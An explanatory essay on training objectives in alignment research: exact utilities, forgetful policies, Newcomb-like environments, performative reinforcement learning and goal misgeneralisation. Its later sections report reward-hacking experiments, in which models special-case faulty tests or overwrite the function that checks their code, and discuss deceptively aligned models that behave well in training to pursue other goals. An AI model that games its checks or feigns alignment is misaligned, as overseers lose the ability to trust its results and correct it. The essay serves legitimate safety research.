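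According to the theorem, every policy with the highest possible expected utility is locally optimal, but a locally optimal policy need not have the highest possible expected utility. To prove the first part, Taylor makes one action slightly more likely after an observation and another less likely by the same amount. To a first approximation, the change in expected utility is proportional to the difference in value between the two actions, added up over the states in which the agent sees that observation. If a policy sometimes takes an action that is not the best by this measure, a small shift towards a better one raises expected utility, so the policy's expected utility was not the highest possible.

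The driver shows why the converse fails. With the first set of payoffs, three policies are locally optimal:

- Always continuing gives 2, the best possible result.
- Always exiting gives 1.
- Continuing a quarter of the time gives 0.875, the worst result of any policy. Continuing and exiting have the same weighted value there, so neither looks like an improvement.

Decision theorists would call the local condition causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by its effects while holding its other choices fixed. The driver's two choices need to change together, but an agent reasoning this way considers them one at a time. Taylor's framework also covers problems in which someone predicts an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent.

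Ordinary training finds policies of this kind. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that they correspond to the points where gradient methods can stop, some of which are not even local maxima. The driver who continues a quarter of the time is at such a point. An unbiased gradient therefore does not guarantee that a memoryless policy will be close to the best memoryless policy.

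### Experiments with forgetful policies

The bad stopping points do not always matter in practice. Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems for forgetful agents, some with millions of possible situations. In one family of these problems, developers test an AI system in simulations that it cannot distinguish from real use. The system does not remember earlier tests, so it has to treat tests and real use alike, just as the driver has to treat both junctions alike.

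A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer when it finishes finished on only 28% of the problems. In the cases that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail and where they knew the best answer, the gradient-based methods also found it. On one larger random problem, however, plain gradient descent typically reached 0.55, and the solver found a policy worth 0.69 without finishing. They also constructed a problem in which all their gradient-based methods end up arbitrarily far below the best policy.

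Plain gradient descent matched the best value found by any method on 44% of the problems. Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far, matched it on about 70%.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) reports much worse results on a tiny task. An agent has to reach a goal in a grid of four cells, but its policy cannot see which cell it is in. The agent can check its position before moving, and it earns a reward for each check. The best memoryless policy makes one check and then moves right or down, depending on the result.

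Across many settings, the standard algorithm Q-learning found the best policy only 3% of the time when part of the state was hidden, compared with 50% when the policy could see the full state. In a related test, most failed runs ended with a policy that never checked and always moved in the same direction. Letting the algorithm use the hidden position during training helped, but success remained uncommon.

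Kohler and colleagues then tried a classification task in which the agent's actions did not affect which example came next. The hidden information no longer caused the same difficulty, and the algorithms consistently found the best policy. This suggests that the missing information, rather than the size of the task, caused the failures on the grid.

All these methods scored an action by the learner's own later choices, or by its estimates of them, so the experiments do not test scores that assume later choices will be aligned. Such scores would be easy to calculate for the grid, because Kohler and colleagues already knew the best memoryless policy.

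## Worlds that respond to the policy itself

Exact utilities score all the outputs at a step against the same state of the world. Christiano's derivation assumes that this state depends on the model's earlier outputs, but not on the probabilities the model assigns to its next output. This assumption fails if other people or systems know the policy and react to it.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may work better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know the cars rarely take risks, drivers may cut them off or refuse to give way. Trips then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

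In 2015, Christiano commented on when such effects matter in response to IAFF-User-111's post *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, while evidential decision theory judges it by the results one should expect after learning that the agent chose it. Christiano pointed out that the two can differ only if the policy is correlated with the world in some way other than through the agent's actions, for example through another agent's beliefs about the policy. He thought that modelling such correlations would take more than reinforcement learning usually provides, and he did not see a good practical way to do it.

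### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. In the version used here, a predictor knows a policy's probabilities but not which output it will draw. The policy can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that always holds 1,000. If the policy takes the opaque box alone with probability p, the predictor puts 1,000,000 in that box with probability p and otherwise leaves it empty. The policy chooses after the predictor has finished.

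| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes gains 1,000 in either column, so training on exact utilities lowers p until the policy nearly always takes both and gets about 1,000. But the policy's overall expected utility is

`J = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p`

which is highest when p is 1. A policy that always takes one box gets 1,000,000.

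REINFORCE goes in the wrong direction because its derivation treats the utilities as constants. Here they depend on the parameters through the predictor, so the gradient has two parts:

`∇J = Σ U(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇U(y)`

REINFORCE estimates only the first sum. In Newcomb's problem, that sum contributes −1,000 per unit of p, because taking one box yields 1,000 less than taking both for a given prediction. The second sum is the predictor's response. Raising p makes a full box more likely whichever output the policy draws, which adds 1,000,000 per unit of p. The true slope is therefore 999,000. More samples would only make the estimate of the first sum more accurate.

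### Where the telescoping sum breaks

Suppose a model plays the game twice and always takes both boxes, while M* would always take one. M* would get 2,000,000 in total and the model gets 2,000, so the model falls short by 1,998,000. The exact utilities give a different result:

| Round | Utility of M*'s output | Utility of the model's output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | −1,000 |
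| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

According to the last column, the model does better than M* by 2,000. In an ordinary telescoping sum, the second row would start at 1,001,000, where the first row ended. Here it starts a million lower, because the utilities in round 1 assume that M* plays round 2 and finds a full box. By round 2, the predictor has responded to the model instead, and the box is empty. The start of the first row is also missing a million, because the predictor had already left the box empty in round 1.

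The situation counts as low-stakes by Christiano's definition, since the two outputs differ in utility by only 1,000. With a latency and constant of 1, his bound over 10,000 rounds is 100,000, but the model's shortfall against M* is 9.99 billion.

### Counting the prediction as a choice

The missing term returns if the predictor runs the policy and training treats that run as one of the policy's choices. Suppose the predictor runs the policy once and fills the opaque box if the run takes only that box. The total utility then depends on the policy's probabilities only through two outputs, the run's and the real choice's. REINFORCE multiplies this total by the gradients of both log-probabilities. On average, the run contributes 1,000,000 to the derivative with respect to p and the real choice contributes −1,000, for the full 999,000.

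The policy must be unable to tell the run from the real choice, just as the forgetful driver cannot tell the two junctions apart. Otherwise it could learn to take one box in the run and both boxes afterwards.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study the same idea from the agent's point of view. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be in the run or in the real choice can expect to gain

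`½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500`

from taking one box, even if it considers only the effects of its action. There are two choices, so the total advantage is again 999,000.

The argument also works for a less accurate predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the policy half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. Always taking one box is then worth 750,000, and always taking both is worth 251,000. The policy makes 1.5 choices on average, a third of them in the predictor's runs. An agent that assigns a probability of one third to being in such a run therefore calculates that taking one box is better by about 332,667 per choice. Over 1.5 choices, this adds up to 499,000, exactly the difference between the two policies.

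Many predictors do not run the policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the prediction is a differentiable function of the policy's probabilities, one can still assign beliefs under which the best policy satisfies causal decision theory, though other policies may satisfy it too. For some responses that jump, no reasonable way of assigning these beliefs always works. Gradient methods also have trouble with jumps. If the predictor fills the box only when p is above 0.9, raising p slightly from 0.5 does not change its response.

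### Predictors that foresee the draw

If the predictor also knew the random numbers that determine the policy's output, it would fill the box exactly when the policy was going to take one box. Training on the payoffs would then teach the policy to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem can include a predictor that predicts individual actions with a fixed accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard agents learned the choice with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem.

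Training on exact utilities would still lead the policy to take both boxes, because the utilities are calculated with the boxes' contents held fixed. In the patient example, holding the state fixed removed a misleading correlation between treatment and bad results. Here, holding the contents fixed removes the correlation between taking one box and finding it full, which evidential decision theorists regard as a good reason to take one box.

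Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examines how the method of scoring affects an agent's choice. If the overseer scores the payoff it observes, the agent's own decision theory determines the choice. If the overseer sees only the action and calculates its expected utility, the overseer's decision theory determines the choice. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an evidential overseer would score taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal overseer would always score taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one. Christiano's utilities are causal in this sense, because they are defined by what would follow if somebody made the model give a certain output.

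### Training against copies

A model's environment can also depend on its policy because it contains copies of the model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on games against itself. In each game, cooperating in effect takes 1 point from the model and gives its copy 2. Two cooperators therefore get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing.

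If the model cooperates with probability p, its average payoff is also p. But defecting earns the model 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. REINFORCE therefore estimates a slope of −1, although the true slope is +1. The estimate leaves out the +2 the model gains because the copy cooperates more often as p rises.

The experiment used groups of 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average payoff against the others in the group. Training converged after 70 steps. Kimi learned to defect, and its average reward fell. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked directly which theory is correct. On a benchmark with 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. The experimenters chose a very simple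 set-up to make the effect easy to observe, so the size of the effect in commercial training is unknown.

Exact utilities need not lead to this result. Cooperating raises the copies' total points by 1 whatever the other copy does, so if people care about both copies' points, the score of each output includes that gain. Developers can get the same effect by rewarding copies for their joint result. This wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem, because only the policy receives anything.

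Readers of the Kimi post disagreed about whether the falling reward meant the training algorithm had failed. One reader thought it obviously had. Another replied that theory predicts the falling reward, and that models which reason causally might even be safer, since coordination between AI systems is a concern.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues developed much of this theory. They study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given how the world responds to that policy. If another action were better, its estimate would eventually be the highest and the learner would change its behaviour.

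In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is not ratifiable, because the opaque box is then full and taking both would gain another 1,000. The only ratifiable policy is to take both, so a value-based learner cannot settle on the best policy, which is to take one.

In another of their examples, one action always pays 1 more than the other, but the payoff of both actions falls by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability that the policy chooses the better-paying action. The best policy has p = 0.505 and gets about 0.5 on average. The only ratifiable policy has p = 1 and gets −24. A learner that keeps choosing the better-paying action becomes more predictable, which lowers the payoff of both actions.

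The local optimality condition in Taylor's theorem is similar, but the best policy always meets it because her framework counts each run of the agent as one of its choices.

Ratifiability does not always conflict with good results. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts an agent's policy and waits in one of two cities. The agent survives only if it goes to the other city. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that takes the action it rates highest, except when it occasionally explores at random, can never give the two cities equal probability, so its policy never converges.

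Bell and colleagues got better results with a softmax learner, which can mix actions. It reliably found the best policy in a version where that policy goes to one of the cities two thirds of the time, as long as they reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which such a learner almost surely never settles, because its updates push it away from the only ratifiable policy.

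They left policy gradient methods to future work. For Newcomb's problem, the calculation above shows that REINFORCE has the same difficulty. A policy that always takes one box gets no update, because it never samples the alternative. But if a policy has any chance of taking both boxes, training increases that chance on average.

### Comparing whole policies

An agent can avoid this problem by comparing policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that may be unable to describe their environment correctly. When an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across those hypotheses.

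In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the transparent box always contains 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. This equals p for a perfect predictor and ½ for one that guesses at random. The expected reward rises with p if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it, which gave it the highest possible expected reward.

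The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment did not test learning. Worst-case reasoning made no difference because the agent had no uncertainty about the rules. An ordinary agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would have made the same choices.

Worst-case reasoning did matter in a separate experiment without a predictor. In some worlds, one of the two options carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds had this risk but a standard Bayesian agent believed that 99% were safe, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

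### When retraining settles on a worse policy

Christiano relies on retraining to adapt a model to new conditions. If those conditions depend on the model, retraining may settle on a policy that suits the conditions it has created, even though another policy would create better conditions. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced this idea for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. It calls a model stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

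*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended this to policies. A simple case of its example has two actions, A and B. If the policy chooses A with probability q, A gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2q and B gives 0.5 + 0.2q. B is better whenever q is above zero, so retraining leads to a policy that always chooses B and gets 0.5. But the average reward is 0.5 + 0.2q(1 − 2q), which reaches 0.525 when q is ¼. Over T = 1,000,000 steps, the stable policy gets 25,000 less total reward than the best one, while √T is only 1,000.

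Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the world responds smoothly to the policy and a penalty in the objective is strong enough to outweigh that response. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that later work also aimed only at stable policies, and they present the first algorithm proved to reach the best policy in polynomial time. The algorithm estimates the full gradient, including the effect of the world's response, by comparing the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces.

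Their guarantee requires the world to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state often enough. It also requires the objective to include a bonus for randomness that is strong compared with the world's response, so "best" means best with that bonus included.

Exact utilities can solve some of these problems without a new algorithm, because they include the effect of each output on people's later behaviour. In the example with A and B, suppose the payoffs depend on the share of A among the last 100 outputs. Choosing A instead of B lowers the immediate reward by 0.4 times the current share, but raises the share by 0.01 for the next 100 steps. If M* chooses A a quarter of the time, the higher share raises its expected reward by 0.001 per step, or 0.1 in total. A therefore has the higher exact utility whenever its share is below ¼, and training moves the policy towards the best mixture.

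Whether exact utilities include people's reactions to a policy depends on how people learn about it. If drivers learn that a car is timid by watching it, each timid manoeuvre affects their behaviour, and the manoeuvre's exact utility includes that effect. If they read about the car's programming before it has driven anywhere, no output caused their reaction, so no output's exact utility includes it.

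### What an aligned model would choose

Whether training has failed in Newcomb's problem depends on what M* would do. If M* would take both boxes, the trained model matches it and has no regret. If M* would take only one, the model falls short by 999,000 in every round. Christiano's definition of M* does not determine which it would do, and philosophers have disagreed about the right choice for more than fifty years.

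*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends taking both boxes in realistic cases. A predictor could do better than chance by using statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages and grades. With the usual amounts of money, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. But someone who thinks it over after the boxes are filled cannot change their grades or the prediction, so Neal concludes that they should take the extra $1,000.

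Neal argues that causal decision theory also recommends taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect. He claims that such accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts. If a mind depends only on how it functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and a person deciding could not tell whether they were the simulation. Taking one box could then cause the predictor to fill the box. Software is easier to copy and run than a person, so this case is more relevant to AI models than to people.

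The main argument for taking one box in general is that agents who do so end up richer. An agent that could commit itself before the prediction would commit to taking one box. Defenders of taking both boxes can accept this and still hold that, once the boxes are filled, an agent gains nothing by leaving 1,000 behind.

For a trained model, the developers can make that earlier commitment. If the predictor examines the finished network, their training affects what the predictor puts in the box, so even developers who accept causal decision theory would want a model that takes one box. If the predictor decided before training began, perhaps by studying the company's earlier models, the same developers would want the model to take both. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about a predictor that relies on a person's DNA at birth, since any commitment the person could make would come too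 late to affect the prediction.

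## Behaviour on inputs that training has not reached

Even in a world that does not respond to the policy, exact utilities correct a model only on the inputs it has seen in training. Suppose a model may face ten yes-or-no questions, and training has taught it the right answers to seven. The other three can be answered in eight ways, so eight rules fit what the model has learned, and only one of them answers all ten questions correctly. More accurate scores on the seven would not help to choose between these rules. Which one the model follows depends on things like the network's architecture, its initial parameters and the order of training.

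The scores also don't reflect what a model learns from them. `U[t](y)` is calculated on the assumption that an aligned model makes every later choice. An output that is right for the current input gets a high score even if reinforcing it teaches the model a rule that fails on other inputs.

### Wrong goals from correct rewards

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that heads for red things instead of doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the same kind of failure in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles,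 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent's skills carry over to new inputs but its behaviour there fits a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead may come from avoiding obstacles better. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that policy did, so it may not have been completely indifferent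 to the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the tests. Going right was still nearly optimal in that training, but the small loss from ignoring the coin was enough to change what the agent learned. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ignored the coin would have missed it in about 41% of the altered levels, or 0.8% of all levels.

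A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

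*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway. It kept receiving penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Shah and colleagues caution that they built many of their other examples to show the problem, so those examples are little evidence of how common it is.

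### Which rule an agent learns

It is hard to predict which of the possible rules an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in similar mazes, where agents mostly chose objects shaped like their training goal.

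Brown and Young's study is much larger. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second kind, for 108 agents in all. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between two objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores.

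The agents also kept some of their preferences for features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even if the second goal had none of those features. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents relied on it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the agents' final preferences considerably. The second stage gave the agents no incentive to lose an old preference, because its mazes contained only the new goal and the preference never lowered their reward there.

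Two parts of one system can learn different rules from the same rewards. The critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent gave its highest ratings to situations next to the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy went straight through instead of stopping there, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So even if a critic's predictions are accurate, the policy may have learned a different goal.

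### Language models that learn to choose option A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a similar test on language models. The researchers turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models with GRPO, with the correct answer always at option A. Each model got a reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. All the rewards were correct, and each model trained on its own answers.

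After the options were shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of the test questions correctly, compared with 82% without the biased training. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen models remained accurate, but size alone did not explain the differences between models.

Some models still worked out the right answer but then chose A. The table gives the share of test questions on which another language model judged the reasoning right but the final choice was wrong. The last column shows the result of 200 further training steps with shuffled options.

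| Model | Trained with shuffled options | Trained with the answer always at A | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

These figures depend on the judge. A simpler check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19% instead of 66% for Qwen2.5-3B.

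The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for models trained on shuffled options. On one test prompt, a biased model had to choose between honest work and something harmful. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The harmful choices came from its rule about positions, not from a preference for harm.

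### Reward hacking after training on honest answers

In all these experiments, the test inputs differed from the training inputs. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which both came from the same distribution. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, and the researchers counted doing so as a hack.

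The experiment had these steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It then hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew up to ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked these by hand.
3. They removed the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model to give the honest answers without it. They call this re-contextualisation.
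4. For comparison, they also trained a model on honest answers with the instruction left in.

On new problems of the same kind, the re-contextualised model hacked significantly more often than the original, and nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on only hacks. Leaving the instruction in made the model hack less than before.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the wrong tests, then wrote a correct program. Training on that answer reinforces the idea of a workaround along with the honest result. Most traces were less suspicious, though,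 and seven of the ten that the researchers picked at random looked innocent.

The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. But re-contextualised training led to more hacking than ordinary training in every model. A model can sometimes pick up traits from a closely related model's outputs even when the text doesn't mention them, but this hidden transfer should be weak between different models, so it probably doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

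### Why the prompt swap matters

This experiment is only weak evidence against Christiano's claim, because his procedure samples outputs from the policy it is training. In the experiment, the model generated the training answers with one prompt and was then trained on them with a different prompt.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that without the instruction, a model thinks about the tests 10% of the time and hacks in half of those cases, for a hacking rate of 5%. With the instruction, it thinks about the tests 60% of the time and again hacks in half of those cases, for a hacking rate of 30%. If the researchers discard the hacks, 43% of the remaining answers include thoughts about the tests. Training the model on these answers with the instruction removed could raise the rate of such thoughts from 10% to 43%. Even if only a fifth of them now led to hacks, the hacking rate would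 be 8.6%, up from 5%.

REINFORCE on the model's own outputs would have the opposite effect, making thoughts about the tests rarer. If honest answers score 1 and hacks score 0, attempts that begin with such thoughts average 0.5, and the others average 1. If these thoughts never led to hacks, attempts that begin with them would score the same as the others, and training would on average leave their frequency unchanged.

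*Perfect labels* says that re-contextualisation is almost certainly not why leading models hack. One reader of the post pointed out that some difference between training and use remained, because training left out all the hacking answers and the evaluation did not. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that a suitable contrast between the sampling and training prompts reduces misbehaviour, but that encouraging misbehaviour during sampling and then removing the encouragement for training strongly increases it.

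Experiments with Qwen3-4B are closer to Christiano's procedure, because the model trained on its own samples. It solved programming problems, and in some runs it could overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, it exploited this loophole in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. After 200 training steps with the loophole open, it did so 79% of the time. A model trained without the loophole exploited it about 0% of the time, even when the researchers opened it for the evaluation. In that case, training on correct rewards did not lead to hacking on a new kind of input.

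The researchers also kept the loophole open but used a perfect detector. When they subtracted the reward a hack had earned, hacking stayed near zero. When they instead dropped hacks from the training data, the final hacking rate was 0.9%, and attempts to overwrite the function became more common during training. Exact utilities would work like the subtraction, because they would give a hack a low score instead of leaving it out of the training data.

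### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Turner suggested the idea behind the perfect-labels experiment and saw its result as support for his view of what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it but does not necessarily become something the agent wants. His claim is about methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning ahead in a learned model of the world.

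Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. This can happen without the robot ever thinking about the button. If it later works out what the button does, it may have no reason to press it, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

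Turner argues that training can select policies for high reward without producing agents that mainly aim for reward. Evolution selected for having many descendants, yet people do not mainly aim for that. Training that selects for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner allows that agents may come to value reward somewhat, but expects this to be a secondary goal. He had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change these conclusions.

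Christiano agreed in a comment that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything. But he pointed out that gradient descent favours policies with high reward, and that once a model understands the world well, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task. He considered this a strong reason to expect reward-seeking, even though gradient descent does not find the best policy. GPT-3 did not start out representing the meanings of words either, but it learned to because doing so lowered the loss. He also doubted the comparison with people, whose brains may do much besides reinforcement learning.

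Turner answered that a policy's lower loss is a reason for training to produce it but does not explain how training would reach it. He imagined an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, worth 1 point each, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, it may avoid the maze to protect its liking for raspberries. It then never eats the blueberry, so training cannot reinforce doing so. Another reader objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the 100 points, and that existing planning algorithms would seek the blueberry.

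In a related discussion, a reader argued that training favours compact policies, and so expected it to produce a general problem-solving ability directed at a few simple goals. The goals need not include reward itself, only something that almost always accompanied it. Turner thought training was more likely to produce a collection of habits, each active in particular situations, because planning everything from scratch wastes time. Others doubted that networks are biased towards compact programs in the relevant sense.

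Exact utilities remove one premise of Christiano's argument. He noted that seeking reward and doing the task well coincide only if developers take extraordinary care to provide perfect rewards. In his low-stakes thought experiment, the developers have done this, so reward-seeking has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

### Good performance in training

In another online exchange, a commenter argued that this should not matter much, because a model that is not optimising the reward will do worse than the optimum in training. On this view, if training gets close to the true optimum, the model will behave safely in use. Hubinger or one of his co-authors on *Risks from Learned Optimization* replied that this fails for deceptively aligned models, which perform well in training for the sake of some other goal. The reply added that training may also settle on a simpler goal that is easier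 to find, even if it earns slightly less reward. The commenter agreed that a network could be deceptive and make "a well-timed error".

Shah and colleagues make the same point by comparing a system that does its task as intended with one that behaves well only to avoid being shut down. The comparison shows that a deceptive model is possible, but not how likely one is.

Good average performance is little evidence of good performance on rare inputs, even if the model is not deceptive. Suppose a model has lost 1,000 units over a million steps, with ρ equal to 1. If its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a version picked at random from the training run loses about 0.001 per input on average. The model could have this average and still lose the full unit every time on a kind of input that makes up a thousandth of the total.

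*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an objective that gives rare situations more weight. Training minimises the largest expected regret across the situations developers can generate, instead of maximising average reward. An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun has low average regret if the coin rarely moves, but high regret in the levels where it does. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

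In small grid worlds, agents trained on randomly generated situations learned wrong goals. Existing methods that search for situations with high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the best policy as measured by regret. Exact utilities would help this search, because developers could use them to measure a policy's regret in each situation. But developers must still be able to generate a situation that reveals the wrong goal. Christiano's objective adds up losses over the inputs that occur, so it gives rare situations no extra weight.

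### What retraining corrects

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano says a core issue is how models generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions they cannot. He thinks this issue cannot be cleanly separated from finding a good objective, and he does not assume that a good objective makes models generalise correctly. When stakes are low, he proposes dealing with generalisation by retraining the model as new inputs arrive.

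For CoinRun, this answer is convincing. If the coin began to appear in random places, an agent that ran past it would miss rewards, and further training would teach it to go for the coin. Exact utilities would make this easier by giving a higher score to each move towards the coin. If ρ is 1 and the agent makes 500 bad moves before it adapts, the total loss is at most 500 units.

In the Tree Gridworld experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learns continuously and never starts over. It gets a reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first, the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its worlds and received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing, and both the trees and its rewards recovered.

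The recovery depended on new trees appearing at a very low minimum rate, even after all the others had gone. When the researchers set this rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and could never recover. Exact utilities would subtract the lost regrowth from the value of each act of chopping, so an agent trained on them should learn restraint sooner. But if no trees can grow back, cutting down the last tree destroys all future reward in that world, so the stakes are no longer low.

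Mishra and colleagues' retraining also supports Christiano's answer, but only in part. It almost eliminated the mismatch between reasoning and answers in Qwen2.5-3B, but reduced it less in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models, retraining on mathematics corrected the mathematics answers much more than answers in other subjects, where the models still chose A about 84% of the time.

In Christiano's procedure, developers would also train on the other subjects as soon as users asked about them. The total loss then depends on how many corrections the model needs. If ρ is 1 and each new kind of input leads to 200 bad outputs before training corrects the model, five new kinds in a million steps would produce a loss of 1,000 units, which equals √T, and fifty would produce a loss of 10,000. A model that generalises well needs fewer corrections, so generalisation affects the bound even when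 every error is temporary.

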